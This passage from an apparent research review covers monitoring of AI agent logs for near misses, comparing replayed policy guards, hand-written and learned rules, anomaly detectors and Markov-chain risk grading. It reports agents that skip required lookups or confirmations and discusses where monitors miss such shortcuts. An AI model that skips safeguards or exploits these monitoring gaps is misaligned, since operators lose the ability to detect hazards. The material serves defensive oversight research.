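| Office: email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% (5 of 46) |

In banking, the benign rate fell by almost half while detection fell by about nine percentage points. This comparison does depend on history, because the same call passes or fails according to what earlier calls returned. But the improvement comes from five runs, and the 95% interval for the new benign rate is 11.5% to 43.4%. Across 22 models, the median reduction was only 8 percentage points. No model had more benign alarms under the new rule, because the rule adds a condition and so can only remove alarms.

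The gain also shrinks when all the rules run together, because a benign run that satisfies the payee rule often triggers another rule. With both specific rules in the set, the share of benign runs flagged across all four kinds of task fell from 29.0% to 24.2% in the pooled runs of many models, and detection hardly changed.

AgentDojo and STAC test attacks, so their figures apply to accidental near misses only by analogy. A rule about unknown payees works because an attacker usually needs money or data to reach an unfamiliar destination. The same rule would miss an agent that misreads an invoice and pays a regular supplier ten times the right amount. A rule that required approval of the exact amount might catch that error, but it can't be tested on these collections because they contain no approvals.

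### What a log has to record

Kekatos and colleagues counted how many runs or records in each collection contain the information that such rules need.

| Information | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| Confirmation by the user | 4.6% | 16.4% | 0% |
| Which object the call affected | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Who received the money or data | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
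| Clock time, state before and after the call, or whether the action is reversible | none | none | none |

AgentDojo has no approvals because the user sends only one message, at the start of the task, and so cannot approve an action the agent proposes later. STAC has several user messages per chain, and a search of their text found permission in 8.1% of chains. Permission came before the harmful step, where it could have changed the rule's result, in only 0.6% of chains.

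In τ-bench, by contrast, the customer can reply throughout the task, and the policy requires confirmation before any change. Kekatos and colleagues searched 1,980 recorded runs and found explicit permission before the change in 1,039 (52.5%). They didn't measure detection on τ-bench because it doesn't label attacks.

The other runs are at least as interesting to someone looking for accidental near misses. About 88.7% of the runs contain a mutating call, and in roughly 700 of these the search found no permission before the change. In some, the agent probably skipped the confirmation, and in others the customer probably agreed in words that the search didn't cover. Someone would have to read the runs to count each group.

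To make more rules testable, the researchers propose that every logged event should have twelve fields:

| Fields | What a rule can check with them |
|---|---|
| actor, tool, action | who did what type of thing |
| object, recipient | whether an approval concerned the same file, booking or payee |
| approval_id | which approval covered the call |
| timestamp, session_id | how old an approval is, and whether a contact was known before this session |
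| source, trust_domain | whether a value came from a trusted database or from text that an outsider could have written |
| state_before, state_after | what the call changed |

A rule is only as reliable as the log data it uses. The software that runs the agent has most of the facts a rule needs when it executes a call, so recording them takes little extra work. But *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 approaches to agent logging and finds that inputs, outputs and execution context are common, while information about what an agent was allowed to do is much rarer.

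In the airline example, the state fields would have saved the reviewer a database query. If the log had stored the booking record as it was before the cancellation, the reviewer could have seen from the purchase date that the customer was right. The twelve fields include only one timestamp, however, so the case of the backup and the deleted folder would need separate events for the start and end of the backup.

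### Correct answers from the wrong order

Rules about order can also measure how closely an agent follows a procedure. Elkoussy and Perez give each rule a weight and calculate a compliance score for a finished trace:

compliance = 1 − (weight of the violated rules ÷ weight of all rules).

They tested seven models on tasks with twelve kinds of procedure, such as loops and branches. The tools performed simple arithmetic, and a program generated the rules from a correct run of each task. The results for four of the models, without any enforcement, were as follows:

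| Model | Correct answers | Checks on the overall sequence passed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 98.9% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94.4% | 15.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 82.8% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 43.3% | 68.6% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost always reached the right number but rarely followed the prescribed order. These violations are not hazards, because adding two numbers too early harms no one, and some occurred because the model sent several calls at once instead of in sequence. Like the τ-bench studies, they show that an agent can reach the right result without following the procedure, but here the violations were identified by exact rules, without a language model judging the traces.

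A compliance score is less useful for finding individual hazards. An agent that satisfies nineteen of twenty equally weighted rules scores 95%, even if it broke the rule that requires approval before a deletion. A reviewer should look at the list of broken rules first and may not need the average.

An agent can also pass a rule because the rule never applied. Elkoussy and Perez required every name in an agent's answer to occur in some tool result, and agents that refused to answer passed because their answers contained no names. The rule about switching off protections was never triggered in AgentDojo because the tasks had no tools that could switch them off. Counting how often each rule's trigger occurred would let an operator distinguish agents that followed the rule from agents that never had a chance to break it.

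### Writing rules by hand

People who know a business can write down many of its rules directly, without describing every permitted sequence. *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) demonstrates this with a weather assistant made of three cooperating agents. One rule requires that after control passes to the greeting agent, the next call is the greeting and the one after that returns control to the main agent. All ten runs with a strong model satisfied the rules, but runs with a small model in two of the three roles sometimes broke them.

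Hand-written rules can work well against known dangers. In tests by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, AgentSpec rules stopped more than 90% of unsafe code executions and every hazardous action by simulated household robots. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the robot rules, 95.6% of their alarms were correct, but the rules found only 71.0% of the hazards.

Most AgentSpec rules concern the current call, although Kekatos and colleagues note that some take history into account. Kamath and colleagues compared AgentSpec with their own system, Agent-C, which enforces rules about order. On customer-service tasks, agents built on open-weight models had an average conformance score of 37.8% without a guard, 82.3% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. Agent-C's score is expected, because it is designed to guarantee conformance to its rules. AgentSpec's lower score suggests that its rules, as Kamath and colleagues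 set them up, left a substantial share of the policy unenforced.

Experts must spend time writing the rules, and they can misstate the procedures. Elkoussy and Perez say they did not study how people make such mistakes or how the mistakes affect the scores. A language model can save some of this effort by deriving rules from a policy document, as it does for the guards in the previous section, but it can also misstate the policy.

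### Learning rules from labelled traces

Tools and models change, and rules that worked at first begin to raise false alarms or miss new dangers. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSpec*, revise existing rules automatically, using traces that people have labelled as safe or unsafe. Their program works with a library of yes-or-no tests, called predicates, such as whether a command deletes files or contacts an outside server. It repeats four steps:

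1. Run the current rules on the labelled traces and collect the false alarms and the missed unsafe runs.
2. Find the smallest combination of predicates that is true of the missed unsafe runs and false of the safe runs that raised alarms.
3. Use these predicates to generate changes to the rules, such as a further condition, an exception or an alternative.
4. Test every candidate on the traces and keep the best one if it improves the result.

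The second step uses inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from positive and negative examples. In the paper's running example, the original rule flags any script that makes a network call. This raises false alarms on scripts that download software with a package manager, so the program adds an exception for package managers. The revised rule still misses a script that steals credentials and reaches the network indirectly, so the program adds an alternative condition that flags any script that reads credentials and contacts an outside host.

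The researchers tested it on 191 traces of code execution and 100 traces of simulated household robots.

| Rules | Precision | Detection rate | False alarms | Missed unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code: written by experts | 54.4% | 97.4% | 31 | 1 |
| Code: revised by AutoSpec | 96.0% | 100% | 2 | 0 |
| Robots: written by experts | 100% | 32.7% | 0 | 35 |
| Robots: revised by AutoSpec | 92.5% | 94.2% | 4 | 3 |

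The expert rules made opposite kinds of errors, and the revision corrected both. Ma and colleagues say these results come from traces the program had not learned from. For the robots, however, the counts imply that the test had 52 unsafe traces, as many as the entire dataset, so it may have included traces the program learned from.

A separate experiment gives more reliable results. The researchers trained the program on 70% of the traces and tested it on the other 30%. For code, all the alarms were correct and the detection rate was 91.7%. For robots, 80.0% of the alarms were correct and the detection rate was 88.9%. The safe code traces may still have made the task easier than real logs would, because the researchers had a model write them to avoid triggering the security predicates.

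AutoSpec doesn't learn rules about order, because its predicates apply to single events and their local context. The researchers leave temporal operators to future work. They expect the same procedure to work with temporal rules, since it only needs candidates it can test on labelled traces. But there are many more possible sequences than single events, and nobody has reported how well the search would handle them.

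Near misses are also hard to learn from, because people may label traces by their outcome. Ma and colleagues label whole traces partly because operators often notice that a session ended badly without knowing which action was at fault. An operator who judged by the outcome would label the airline run as safe, since the customer got the refund she was owed. If a rule flagged the missing lookup, the flag would look like a false alarm, and the program might add an exception to suppress it. To learn rules that find near misses, the program needs labels from people who judged the procedure regardless of the result.

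### Hazards nobody foresaw

A rule that requires a safeguard can find hazards that nobody thought of, so the usual objection that rules find only foreseen hazards applies less to it. For example, a rule that every cancellation needs an earlier look at the booking record covers customers who lie, misremember the date or confuse two bookings, even if whoever wrote it imagined none of these cases. A rule that bans a particular dangerous command is more limited, because an agent may do the same damage with another command.

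Broad templates extend this further. Kekatos and colleagues chose their five types of action by meaning, without regard to any benchmark's tools, and the resulting rules flagged 71.8% of the STAC chains. However, they also raised many alarms on ordinary work, and they missed the chains that ended with a changed calendar or spam filter because even these broad categories don't cover such changes. Adding a category for every kind of change would close some of these gaps, but on logs without approvals the monitor would then flag almost every run that changed anything.

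Learned rules can combine predicates in ways that no expert had written down, as with the script that read credentials and contacted an outside host, but they can use only the 16 to 24 predicates in each library. Ma and colleagues suggest that an unsafe trace that no revision can catch shows where the library needs a new predicate. Somebody must first recognise the trace as unsafe, which is less likely when the run did no harm.

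## Does an unusual sequence mean a hazardous one?

Someone has to write each detection rule or label the traces it is learned from. Anomaly detection can avoid much of this work. A program learns from past traces what normal runs look like, scores each new run by its distance from them, and flags runs that score above a threshold. It can flag behaviour that no rule covers, but it finds hazards only if hazardous behaviour is rare, and skipped checks are often common.

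### Scoring the surprise of a step

A simple score measures how improbable a step was, given what came just before it. If P is the share of past cases in which the same step followed, its surprise is

−log₂ P,

measured in bits. A step that followed in half of the past cases scores 1 bit, one that followed in a quarter scores 2 bits, and each further halving adds another bit.

Suppose an airline has 10,000 logged runs in which a customer asked to cancel. Agents that opened the booking record always did so right after reading the refund rules. The invented counts for the call after get_refund_rules are:

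| Next call | Runs | Share | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| get_booking (the required check) | 8,490 | 84.9% | 0.2 bits |
| cancel_booking (check skipped) | 1,500 | 15% | 2.7 bits |
| get_airport_map (harmless) | 10 | 0.1% | 10.0 bits |

A threshold of 5 bits flags the ten runs in which the agent looked at a map and misses all 1,500 in which it skipped the check. Lowering the threshold to 2.5 bits flags the skipped checks too, but the map lookups still come first in the reviewer's queue. No threshold can flag the skipped checks without also flagging the map lookups, because the lookups score higher.

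A rate of 15% is within the range the IBM study found for runs with a mutating call. In tests by Kang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 skipped lookups at about twice that rate, and a step that common would score only 1.6 bits.

### A profile of tool order and data

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) builds a profile of an agent from the tool calls that pass through a gateway, a program between the agent and its tools. The profile uses the name, arguments, result and order of each call, but not the agent's instructions or reasoning. The paper tests this method on an agent that refers patients to hospital departments and on one that submits purchase requests for a car manufacturer.

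The method has four steps:

1. Give each tool a level, starting from the earliest position at which it occurs in any training run. Tools on the same level count as interchangeable.
2. Split each run into units with one tool per level. If the agent consulted both orthopaedics and psychiatry, the run becomes two units, one for each department.
3. Have a language model write down the conditions for each unit, such as knee pain or arm pain for a referral to orthopaedics.
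4. For a new run, check whether every unit occurred in the training runs. If so, have a language model compare the run's data with the conditions.

The output is a yes-or-no verdict. The dataset has 1,300 benign and 300 abnormal runs for each agent. In half of the abnormal runs, an improper request or malicious text in a tool result causes a new sequence. The other half follow a familiar sequence with wrong data, as when the referral tool sends a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

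| Language model used | Clinic: detection rate | Clinic: false alarm rate | Purchasing: detection rate | Purchasing: false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.3% | 3.3% | 93.3% | 7.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.0% | 7.7% | 93.3% | 6.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 93.3% | 36.0% | 71.3% | 21.7% |

The false alarm rates in the table are calculated from the paper's precision and accuracy figures, because the paper doesn't include them. The calculation assumes that each test had 300 benign and 300 abnormal runs, which fits the published numbers. The profile clearly helped, since DeepSeek-V3 detected only 77.7% of the abnormal clinic runs without it. The results also depend heavily on the language model, as Gemma flagged more than a third of the benign clinic runs.

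Liu, Ruan and colleagues also tried the method on a company's agent that searches code for vulnerabilities, where it detected 132 of 140 sequences that testers had altered. In one of them, the agent wrote its report before the runtime check that should have come first. This is closer to a skipped check than most attacks are, but the paper doesn't report how many false alarms the method raised in this test.

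### A finite-state machine built from a whole corpus

In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) summarise thousands of runs in one finite-state machine, which is a set of states with permitted transitions between them. They first replace every message and tool call with a short label, such as the name of the function. Each state represents the most recent label, so the machine has one state per label plus a starting state. A transition leads from one state to another if the second label came right after the first anywhere in the corpus. They delete transitions that occurred only once as noise, unless a state has no other outgoing transition.

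Across twelve public datasets of coding, web browsing, customer service and other tasks, the machines had 7 to 43 states. On average, each one could replay at least 99.7% of the steps in a run it wasn't built from.

The transition counts also give the probabilities used in the surprise score. Cho and colleagues add one to every count, because a step with a count of zero would otherwise have infinite surprise. They score a whole run by its mean surprise, its largest single surprise and three related measures. Averaging brings the scores closer together without changing their order. If the other four steps of a five-step run score 0.2 bits each, the run with the skipped check averages 0.7 bits and the run with the airport map averages 2.2.

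In most of their tests, an anomaly is a failed task. They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing would give 0.5, and checking only how much of a run the machine could replay did no better.

A classifier trained on runs labelled as successes or failures reached between 0.703 and 0.941. It used the surprise scores along with message lengths, error rates and the number of visits to each state. A score that needed no failure labels reached 0.747 and 0.653 on two coding datasets, about five percentage points below the classifier on the same data.

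Cho and colleagues also built a simple monitor that raises an alarm mainly when an agent keeps returning to the same states. Its published precision, detection rate and improvement over chance are enough to calculate the false alarm rate:

| Dataset | Share of runs that failed | Detection rate | Precision | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent (coding) | 84% | 95.5% | 85.9% | about 84% |
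| τ²-bench airline | 60% | 79.2% | 76.0% | about 37% |
| τ²-bench retail | 33% | 60.0% | 31.0% | about 65% |
| SWE-smith (coding) | 16% | 100% | 16.0% | about 100% |

The 85.9% precision on SWE-agent looks good only because most of the runs failed. The monitor also flagged about 84% of the successful runs. A much stricter setting produced no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of the failures.

Researchers simulated something close to a skipped check by deleting a single step from recorded runs, then tested whether the machine could still replay them. It rejected 77% of the damaged airline runs, 80% of the retail runs and 61% of the telephone support runs, and accepted the rest. A real skipped lookup would probably pass more often, because the deletion could remove a call but leave its reply behind, which looks odd. An agent that skips the call gets no reply.

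The state labels make this worse. In the retail traces, every tool's reply has the same label, so the state after a reply doesn't show which tool was called. With such labels, a cancellation right after checking the booking record is the same transition as one right after checking the refund rules. The classifier could still use the absence of get_booking from a run, but only if such runs were labeled bad, and τ²-bench counts a near miss as a success.

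### A model trained on damaged runs

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TrajAD*, give a language model examples of what can go wrong. They started with 37,625 recorded runs covering mathematics, reasoning, coding, web navigation and simulated physical tasks, and used a model to remove those with incoherent reasoning. For most of the remaining 34,436 runs, a language model then produced a damaged copy by introducing a fault at a chosen step and continuing from there. The faults were of three kinds, in roughly equal numbers:

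- **Task failure:** the agent reasons wrongly or makes a wrong call.
- **Inefficiency:** the agent takes a loop or detour that doesn't change the outcome.
- **Unwarranted continuation:** the agent carries on although the task is impossible or already finished.

The researchers chose where to introduce the fault, so every damaged run had a label for the faulty step. Reviewers read 500 samples and agreed with 96.2% of the labels for fault type and 94.5% of the labels for fault position.

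The resulting dataset has 63,484 runs, half of them damaged. The researchers used it to train Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to read a task with the agent's reasoning, calls and results, and to name the first faulty step if there is one. Training raised the model's detection rate from 69.0% to 82.5% and its precision from 79.1% to 82.9%. The trained model, TrajAD, identified the right step and gave a roughly matching description of the error in 53.8% of cases, up from 5.5% before training.

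TrajAD has no published false alarm rate. Readers can't calculate one either, because the paper doesn't make clear whether precision and detection rate are for the damaged runs alone or averaged over both groups. The test may also be easier than real logs, because the damaged copies contain text written by the model that produced them, and TrajAD may have learned to recognise that model's style.

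The formal definition of inefficiency conflicts with the search for near misses. Under this definition, a run is inefficient if a shorter one would have achieved the same outcome. In the booking example, the agent that skipped the lookup made five calls. A careful agent would have made six and reached the same result, so the careful run would count as the anomaly. The training data doesn't label such lookups as faults, because the researchers inserted the redundant steps themselves, but a model that learns to penalise steps with no effect on the outcome could flag checks like the lookup.

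### Which results concern runs that ended well

| Method | What counted as an anomaly | Runs that ended well |
|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis | attacks and deliberately wrong data | outcome not scored |
| Finite-state machines | failed tasks in eight datasets, unsafe runs in one | normal in the eight datasets |
| TrajAD | failures, wasted steps, and carrying on when the agent should have stopped | anomalies if they contained wasted steps |

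None of the three studies measured how many near misses its method finds. TrajAD's inefficient runs ended well, but wasted steps mostly add cost rather than hazard, and the paper gives no separate error rates for them. The unsafe runs come from ATBench, a safety benchmark on which the classifier by Cho and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.894. This is their most relevant result, but it required labels for safe and unsafe runs and doesn't separate unsafe runs that did damage from those that didn't.

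TraceAegis's tests with wrong data are also useful for studying runs without an attacker, because a faulty tool could cause the same errors. With DeepSeek-V3, the method caught 148 of 150 such runs at the clinic and 130 of 150 in purchasing. However, the logs of these runs showed a mismatch between the request and the agent's action, unlike the booking run, where the two matched.

### How a shortcut becomes normal

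All three methods can learn to treat an unsafe sequence as normal if it appears in their training runs. TraceAegis is especially vulnerable because a single run can be enough. Suppose one training run goes straight from the refund rules to the cancellation, skipping the lookup. The cancellation's earliest position is then third, the same as the lookup's, so the two calls share a level and count as interchangeable. The method would split even a careful run into one unit with the lookup and another with the cancellation, and the second unit is identical to the shortcut. Adding careful runs doesn't help, since new runs can only add relations to the profile.

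Comparing the data might not catch the shortcut either. The language model's instructions allow a missing value to match any condition, so a blank booking date would pass.

A finite-state machine drops transitions that occurred only once, so the shortcut must occur at least twice to be kept. If agents take the shortcut in 15% of runs, the probability that it occurs at least twice in 40 runs is about 99%. In TrajAD, a recorded run in which the agent skipped a check but reasoned coherently would enter the training data as a normal example.

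In the TraceAegis dataset, a run is "benign" if the request was valid and the tools gave the expected replies, so the benign runs may include near misses, as in AgentDojo.

### Training only on vetted runs

Removing unsafe runs before training can correct the ranking, but only if the vetting misses few of them. In the airline example, removing all 1,500 shortcuts would leave 8,500 runs. With one added to each count and 17 possible labels, as in the τ²-bench airline data, the shortcut would then score about 13 bits and the airport map 9.6, so the hazard would rank above the harmless call. If the vetting missed a tenth of the shortcuts, their score would fall to 5.8 bits and the map would again rank higher.

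Removing failed runs is much easier than vetting, but it doesn't solve the problem because near misses have the right result. On τ²-bench, Cho and colleagues built one machine from successful runs and another from failed runs, and the two had the same structure. Training only on successes would therefore have permitted the same transitions. The vetting has to examine the process, for example by replaying policy guards on the training runs. An operator who can do that can also run the guards on new logs, so anomaly detection would mainly help find hazards that the guards don't cover.

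The published evidence for vetting is indirect. Liu, Zhang and colleagues vetted their runs for coherent reasoning but didn't compare training on those runs with training on unvetted ones. A more direct experiment, based on their approach, would be to delete the lookup from a careful run, keep the correct ending, and train a model to detect the omission.

### Separate models for each type of task

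A call that is rare overall may be routine in one kind of task, and using a separate model for that kind of task removes false alarms. If an agent uses a baggage tool in 0.1% of all steps but in 5% of steps when handling lost luggage, a separate model for luggage runs lowers the call's surprise from 10 bits to 4.3.

Using a separate model for each type of task can also hide hazards. Suppose a tenth of all runs are cancellations and agents skip the check in 15% of those. Cancellations with a skipped check then make up 1.5% of all runs, a surprisal of 6.1 bits. A separate model for cancellations gives the skipped check a surprisal of only 2.7 bits.

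Some specialisation is unavoidable because different systems have different tools. When Cho and colleagues replayed traces from one dataset on a machine built from another, the machine could follow at most 51% of the steps. A model that reads text may need less specialisation. TrajAD detected faults in simulated physical tasks almost as well when its training data contained no such tasks, although it located the faulty step less often (38.3% of cases instead of 52.5%).

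Results on familiar tasks can be misleading, as Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, demonstrates. The study trained classifiers to distinguish attacked sessions from benign ones, using a dataset with 80 tasks, 605 benign sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. In one test, sessions from the same task could appear in both the training and the test data. In the other, all test tasks were new. The table gives the AUROC for one type of neural network:

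| Information about each call | Tasks shared with training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name, length of the reply, a number computed from the arguments | 0.898 | 0.640 |
| Meaning of the arguments and the reply | 0.992 | 0.891 |

Without the text of the calls, most of the apparent accuracy came from recognising tasks and disappeared on new ones. The automata study may have the same problem. Cho and colleagues split their runs at random, and on τ²-bench four models attempted the same tasks, so a task could easily appear in both the training and test data. Their AUROCs of 0.779 to 0.941 on those datasets may therefore be higher than they would be on tasks an agent hasn't handled before.

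### Adding the content of calls

The second row of the table is also the best evidence for including content. Adding content raised the AUROC on new tasks from 0.640 to 0.891, and ensembles of decision trees using the same kind of information reached 0.975. The attacks altered arguments and replies, so we would expect to find traces of them there. However, the result may be confounded, because the attacked sessions all came from one model, GLM-4-Flash, while eight models produced the benign ones. A classifier could gain some accuracy by recognising how a model writes its arguments.

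Liu, Ruan and colleagues measured the effect of content by switching off the conditions in TraceAegis. With DeepSeek-V3, the detection rate fell from 96.3% to 91.7% and precision from 96.7% to 89.9%. Half of the abnormal runs had a familiar order of calls, so checking order alone could hardly have detected 91.7% of all abnormal runs. The language model presumably still used the content in some other way, so the experiment probably understates how much content contributes.

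Examining the content of tool calls helps when something in the log is wrong, such as a referral to the wrong department or a payment to an attacker's account. Every argument and reply in the booking run was correct, so finding the skipped check still requires something like a replayed policy guard.

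## How close did a harmless run come to harm?

Replaying a guard on a log or checking a rule about the order of actions gives a yes-or-no result, and an anomaly score measures only how rare a sequence is. A reviewer who has 50 near misses and time to read ten also needs to know how likely runs like each one are to end in harm. Nuclear regulators have calculated such probabilities for decades, and a few research groups now estimate them for agents.

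### Grading events at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started its Accident Sequence Precursor program in 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. A precursor is an event that left the reactor core undamaged but could have damaged it if more had gone wrong. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) gives two ways to grade one:

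- If something upset the plant, such as a loss of outside power, the grade is the probability of core damage given that upset.
- If equipment was broken but nothing upset the plant, the grade is the increase in the probability of core damage over the time the equipment was broken.

An event generally counts as a precursor if its grade is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if its grade is at least one in a thousand.

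The analysts calculate the grade with an event tree. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) describes a tree that starts with the upset and branches at each safety function that should respond. Each branch has a failure probability, which the early analysts estimated from the plants' operating records. The analysts enter the failures that occurred, allow for repairs by the operators, and calculate how likely the remaining protection was to fail.

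The same arithmetic applies to the airline booking. Suppose 5% of customers who say they booked today are wrong, and a later audit misses 40% of wrong refunds. The agent skipped the lookup, so that safeguard failed with probability 1, and the probability of a lasting loss is 1 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 2%. If agents misread the record in 1% of lookups, the probability for a run with the lookup is 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02%. Skipping the lookup raised the risk by 1.98 percentage points.

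This customer was right, but the calculation deliberately excludes that. The NRC's analysts do something similar. When a hurricane cut off outside power to the St. Lucie plant in 1979 and an emergency generator failed to start, the reactor was already in cold shutdown. The analysts assumed a 75% probability that the same event could have occurred with the reactor running.

| Event | What happened | Grade |
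|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry 1, 1975 | An engineer looking for air leaks with a candle started a cable fire, and the unit lost all its emergency core cooling. | 40% |
| Davis-Besse, December 1977 | A test showed that neither emergency feedwater pump would work. | 3% |
| Davis-Besse, 2002 | The plant had cracked nozzles, a degraded reactor vessel head and other faults. | 0.6% |
| South Texas 1, 2024 | The plant lost outside power, and its emergency generators started. | 0.0004% |

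The Davis-Besse pumps are the closest parallel to a skipped check, because a safeguard was missing while nothing needed it. A grade describes a class of similar events, because the graded event is already over. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Accident Sequence Precursors for Nuclear Reactors* explains the 39% figure for Browns Ferry, from the NRC's 1982 report, as the likelihood of core damage if another fire disabled that much equipment.

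Detailed grading takes expert time, so the program screens event reports first. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), plants filed 165 reports in 2024. Initial screening removed 141, and nine of the other 24 turned out to be precursors. Inspectors found a tenth precursor that no plant had reported. Over the ten years to 2024, two of the 74 precursors accounted for about 65% of the total risk. An operator whose near misses had a similar distribution of risk would learn little from counting them.

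### A Markov chain with three states

Most agents have no event tree, but an operator with many logged runs can count how often runs move from one condition to another. The operator can use these counts to build a Markov chain, which is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them that depend only on the current state. The states describe levels of risk, and one of them is the harm itself. The surprise scores in the previous section also used the probabilities of moves, but to measure rarity.

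Suppose a run can be safe, exposed or violated. "Exposed" might mean that the agent has read confidential data, and "violated" that it has sent the data to an outsider. At each step, a safe run becomes exposed with probability 0.2, and an exposed run becomes violated with probability 0.1. Otherwise the run stays where it is. A run that starts out safe then has these probabilities:

| After step | Safe | Exposed | Violated |
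|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | 64% | 34% | 2% |
| 3 | 51.2% | 43.4% | 5.4% |

Each row is calculated from the one above. At step 3, for example, the 2% of runs already violated stay violated, and a tenth of the 34% exposed join them, for a total of 5.4%. An exposed run has a 0.9³ = 72.9% chance of avoiding violation for three steps, and so a 27.1% chance of violation within them.

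To rank finished runs, a reviewer can grade each one by the probability assigned to the worst state it reached. A run that was ever exposed scores 27.1%, and one that stayed safe scores 5.4%. The NRC grades upsets in a similar way.

Grading a run by its worst state doesn't account for how long the exposure lasted. With a 10% chance of violation at each exposed step, an agent that took six such steps had a 1 − 0.9⁶ = 46.9% chance of at least one violation, compared with 10% for an agent that took one. Grading by the number of exposed steps would separate runs that tie on their worst state, and it resembles the NRC's method for broken equipment.

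### States built from data, tools and reversibility

Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, fitted such a chain to 357 runs by agents built on Claude Sonnet. The agents attempted 40 simulated office and technical tasks, and each run had between 2 and 25 steps. The researchers describe the state of a run by three things:

- the most sensitive data the agent has read so far, in five levels from none to credentials
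- the most powerful tool it has used so far, in four levels from read-only access to network access
- whether its actions can be undone fully, partly or not at all

The three scales give 60 combinations, which twelve rules sort into five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. A run is classed as violated if the agent has read sensitive data or credentials, used a network tool, and done something irreversible. Fixed rules classified 85% of the steps, and a smaller model, Claude Haiku, classified the rest.

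From 285 of the runs, Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated the probability of each move in a single step:

| From | To safe | To mild | To elevated | To critical | To violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 54% | 32% | 14% | – | – |
| **Mild** | – | 74% | 13% | under 1% | 13% |
| **Elevated** | – | – | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| **Critical** | – | – | – | 93% | 7% |

Over five steps, a mild run has a 46.3% probability of violation and a critical run only 29.5%. A reviewer who ranked runs by these figures would read the mild ones first. The odd order arises because the table mixes different kinds of task. Mild states occurred disproportionately often in communication tasks, where every run ended in violation, while critical states occurred in all kinds. The researchers therefore fitted a separate chain to each kind of task:

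| Kind of task | Runs | Violations | Probability of violation within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 85.1% from mild, 96.9% from elevated |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 56% to 67% from any state |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | under 5% from any state |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | under 5% from any state |

Their monitor looks up the probability for the current state and kind of task, and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold. They tested it on the other 72 runs, 38 of which contained a violation. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

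| Monitor | Violating runs flagged (of 38) | Safe runs flagged (of 34) |
|---|---|---|
| Search for risky tools | 17 (44.7%) | 19 (55.9%) |
| Language model judging each step alone | 20 (52.6%) | 13 (38.2%) |
| Language model that also sees the last three actions | 22 (57.9%) | 16 (47.1%) |
| Markov chain | 36 (94.7%) | 4 (11.8%) |

The chain's alarms came 3.7 steps before the violation on average. The 95% intervals are 83% to 99% for its detection rate and 5% to 27% for its false alarm rate. Dhodapkar and Pishori attribute the tool search's poor result to alarms that often came too late. Late alarms don't matter to someone reading finished logs, so this comparison probably understates how useful the simpler monitors would be for a review.

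### How much the chain adds to the kind of task

A much simpler monitor would flag every communication and data-handling run and no others. According to the table of task categories, it would catch 180 of the 186 violations (96.8%) across all 357 runs and raise 20 false alarms in the 171 safe runs (11.7%). Dhodapkar and Pishori didn't test this baseline on their 72 test runs, but its figures on the full set are very close to those of their monitor.

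The closeness results from where the alarm threshold falls in each category. Dhodapkar and Pishori found that thresholds of about 0.4 to 0.5 worked best. In data handling, the probability of violation exceeds 0.5 from every state, so such a threshold flags every run. In the two technical categories, the probability never reaches 0.05, so it flags none. In these three categories, the agent's actions hardly affect the alarm. The chain may still help with timing in the communication tasks, but the published results don't establish that it can distinguish a dangerous run from a safe one within a category.

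A small test with another model is consistent with this. In 19 runs by agents built on Claude Haiku, every communication run again ended in a violation and no technical run did. The researchers say the sample is too small for firm conclusions, but suggest the task's structure may matter more than the model.

### What counts as a violation

The labels are also a problem because the classifier that supplies the monitor's states decides which runs contain a violation, so the test measures how well the monitor predicts a later output of its own classifier. Nobody independently established that data had leaked. The classifier can't read the body of an email, so an agent that removed all personal details before sending a summary gets the same label as one that pasted in the raw records. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the violation rate in communication tasks. The comparison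 with the language-model judges is also hard to interpret, because some of the judgments counted as mistakes may have been correct.

The classification also discards the order of events, keeping the most sensitive data and the most powerful tool from any point in the run. If an agent emails a harmless notice, then opens a customer file, and later makes an irreversible change on the same machine, the run counts as violated even though the agent never sent the file anywhere.

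These rules would miss the actual hazard at the airline. If customer records count as sensitive, the booking run ends in violation because the agent read customer data and then sent an email. A careful run, in which the agent also checked the date of purchase, would get the same label. A useful chain for this airline would need a state such as "refund sent, date of purchase unknown".

The 171 runs that never reached a violation are the most interesting part of the dataset for someone reviewing harmless runs, but the study doesn't examine how close they came to one. The four false alarms in the test may include near misses, in which the agent was heading for a leak but happened to finish before it occurred.

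### Why violation looks certain

Dhodapkar and Pishori calculate that every agent will commit a violation if it runs unsupervised for long enough. This follows from the design of their chain, in which risk levels never fall, every level has some path to violation, and "violated" is the only state that a run can't leave. Runs in the three-state chain also always reach violation, after an average of 10 steps from the exposed state and 15 from the safe state.

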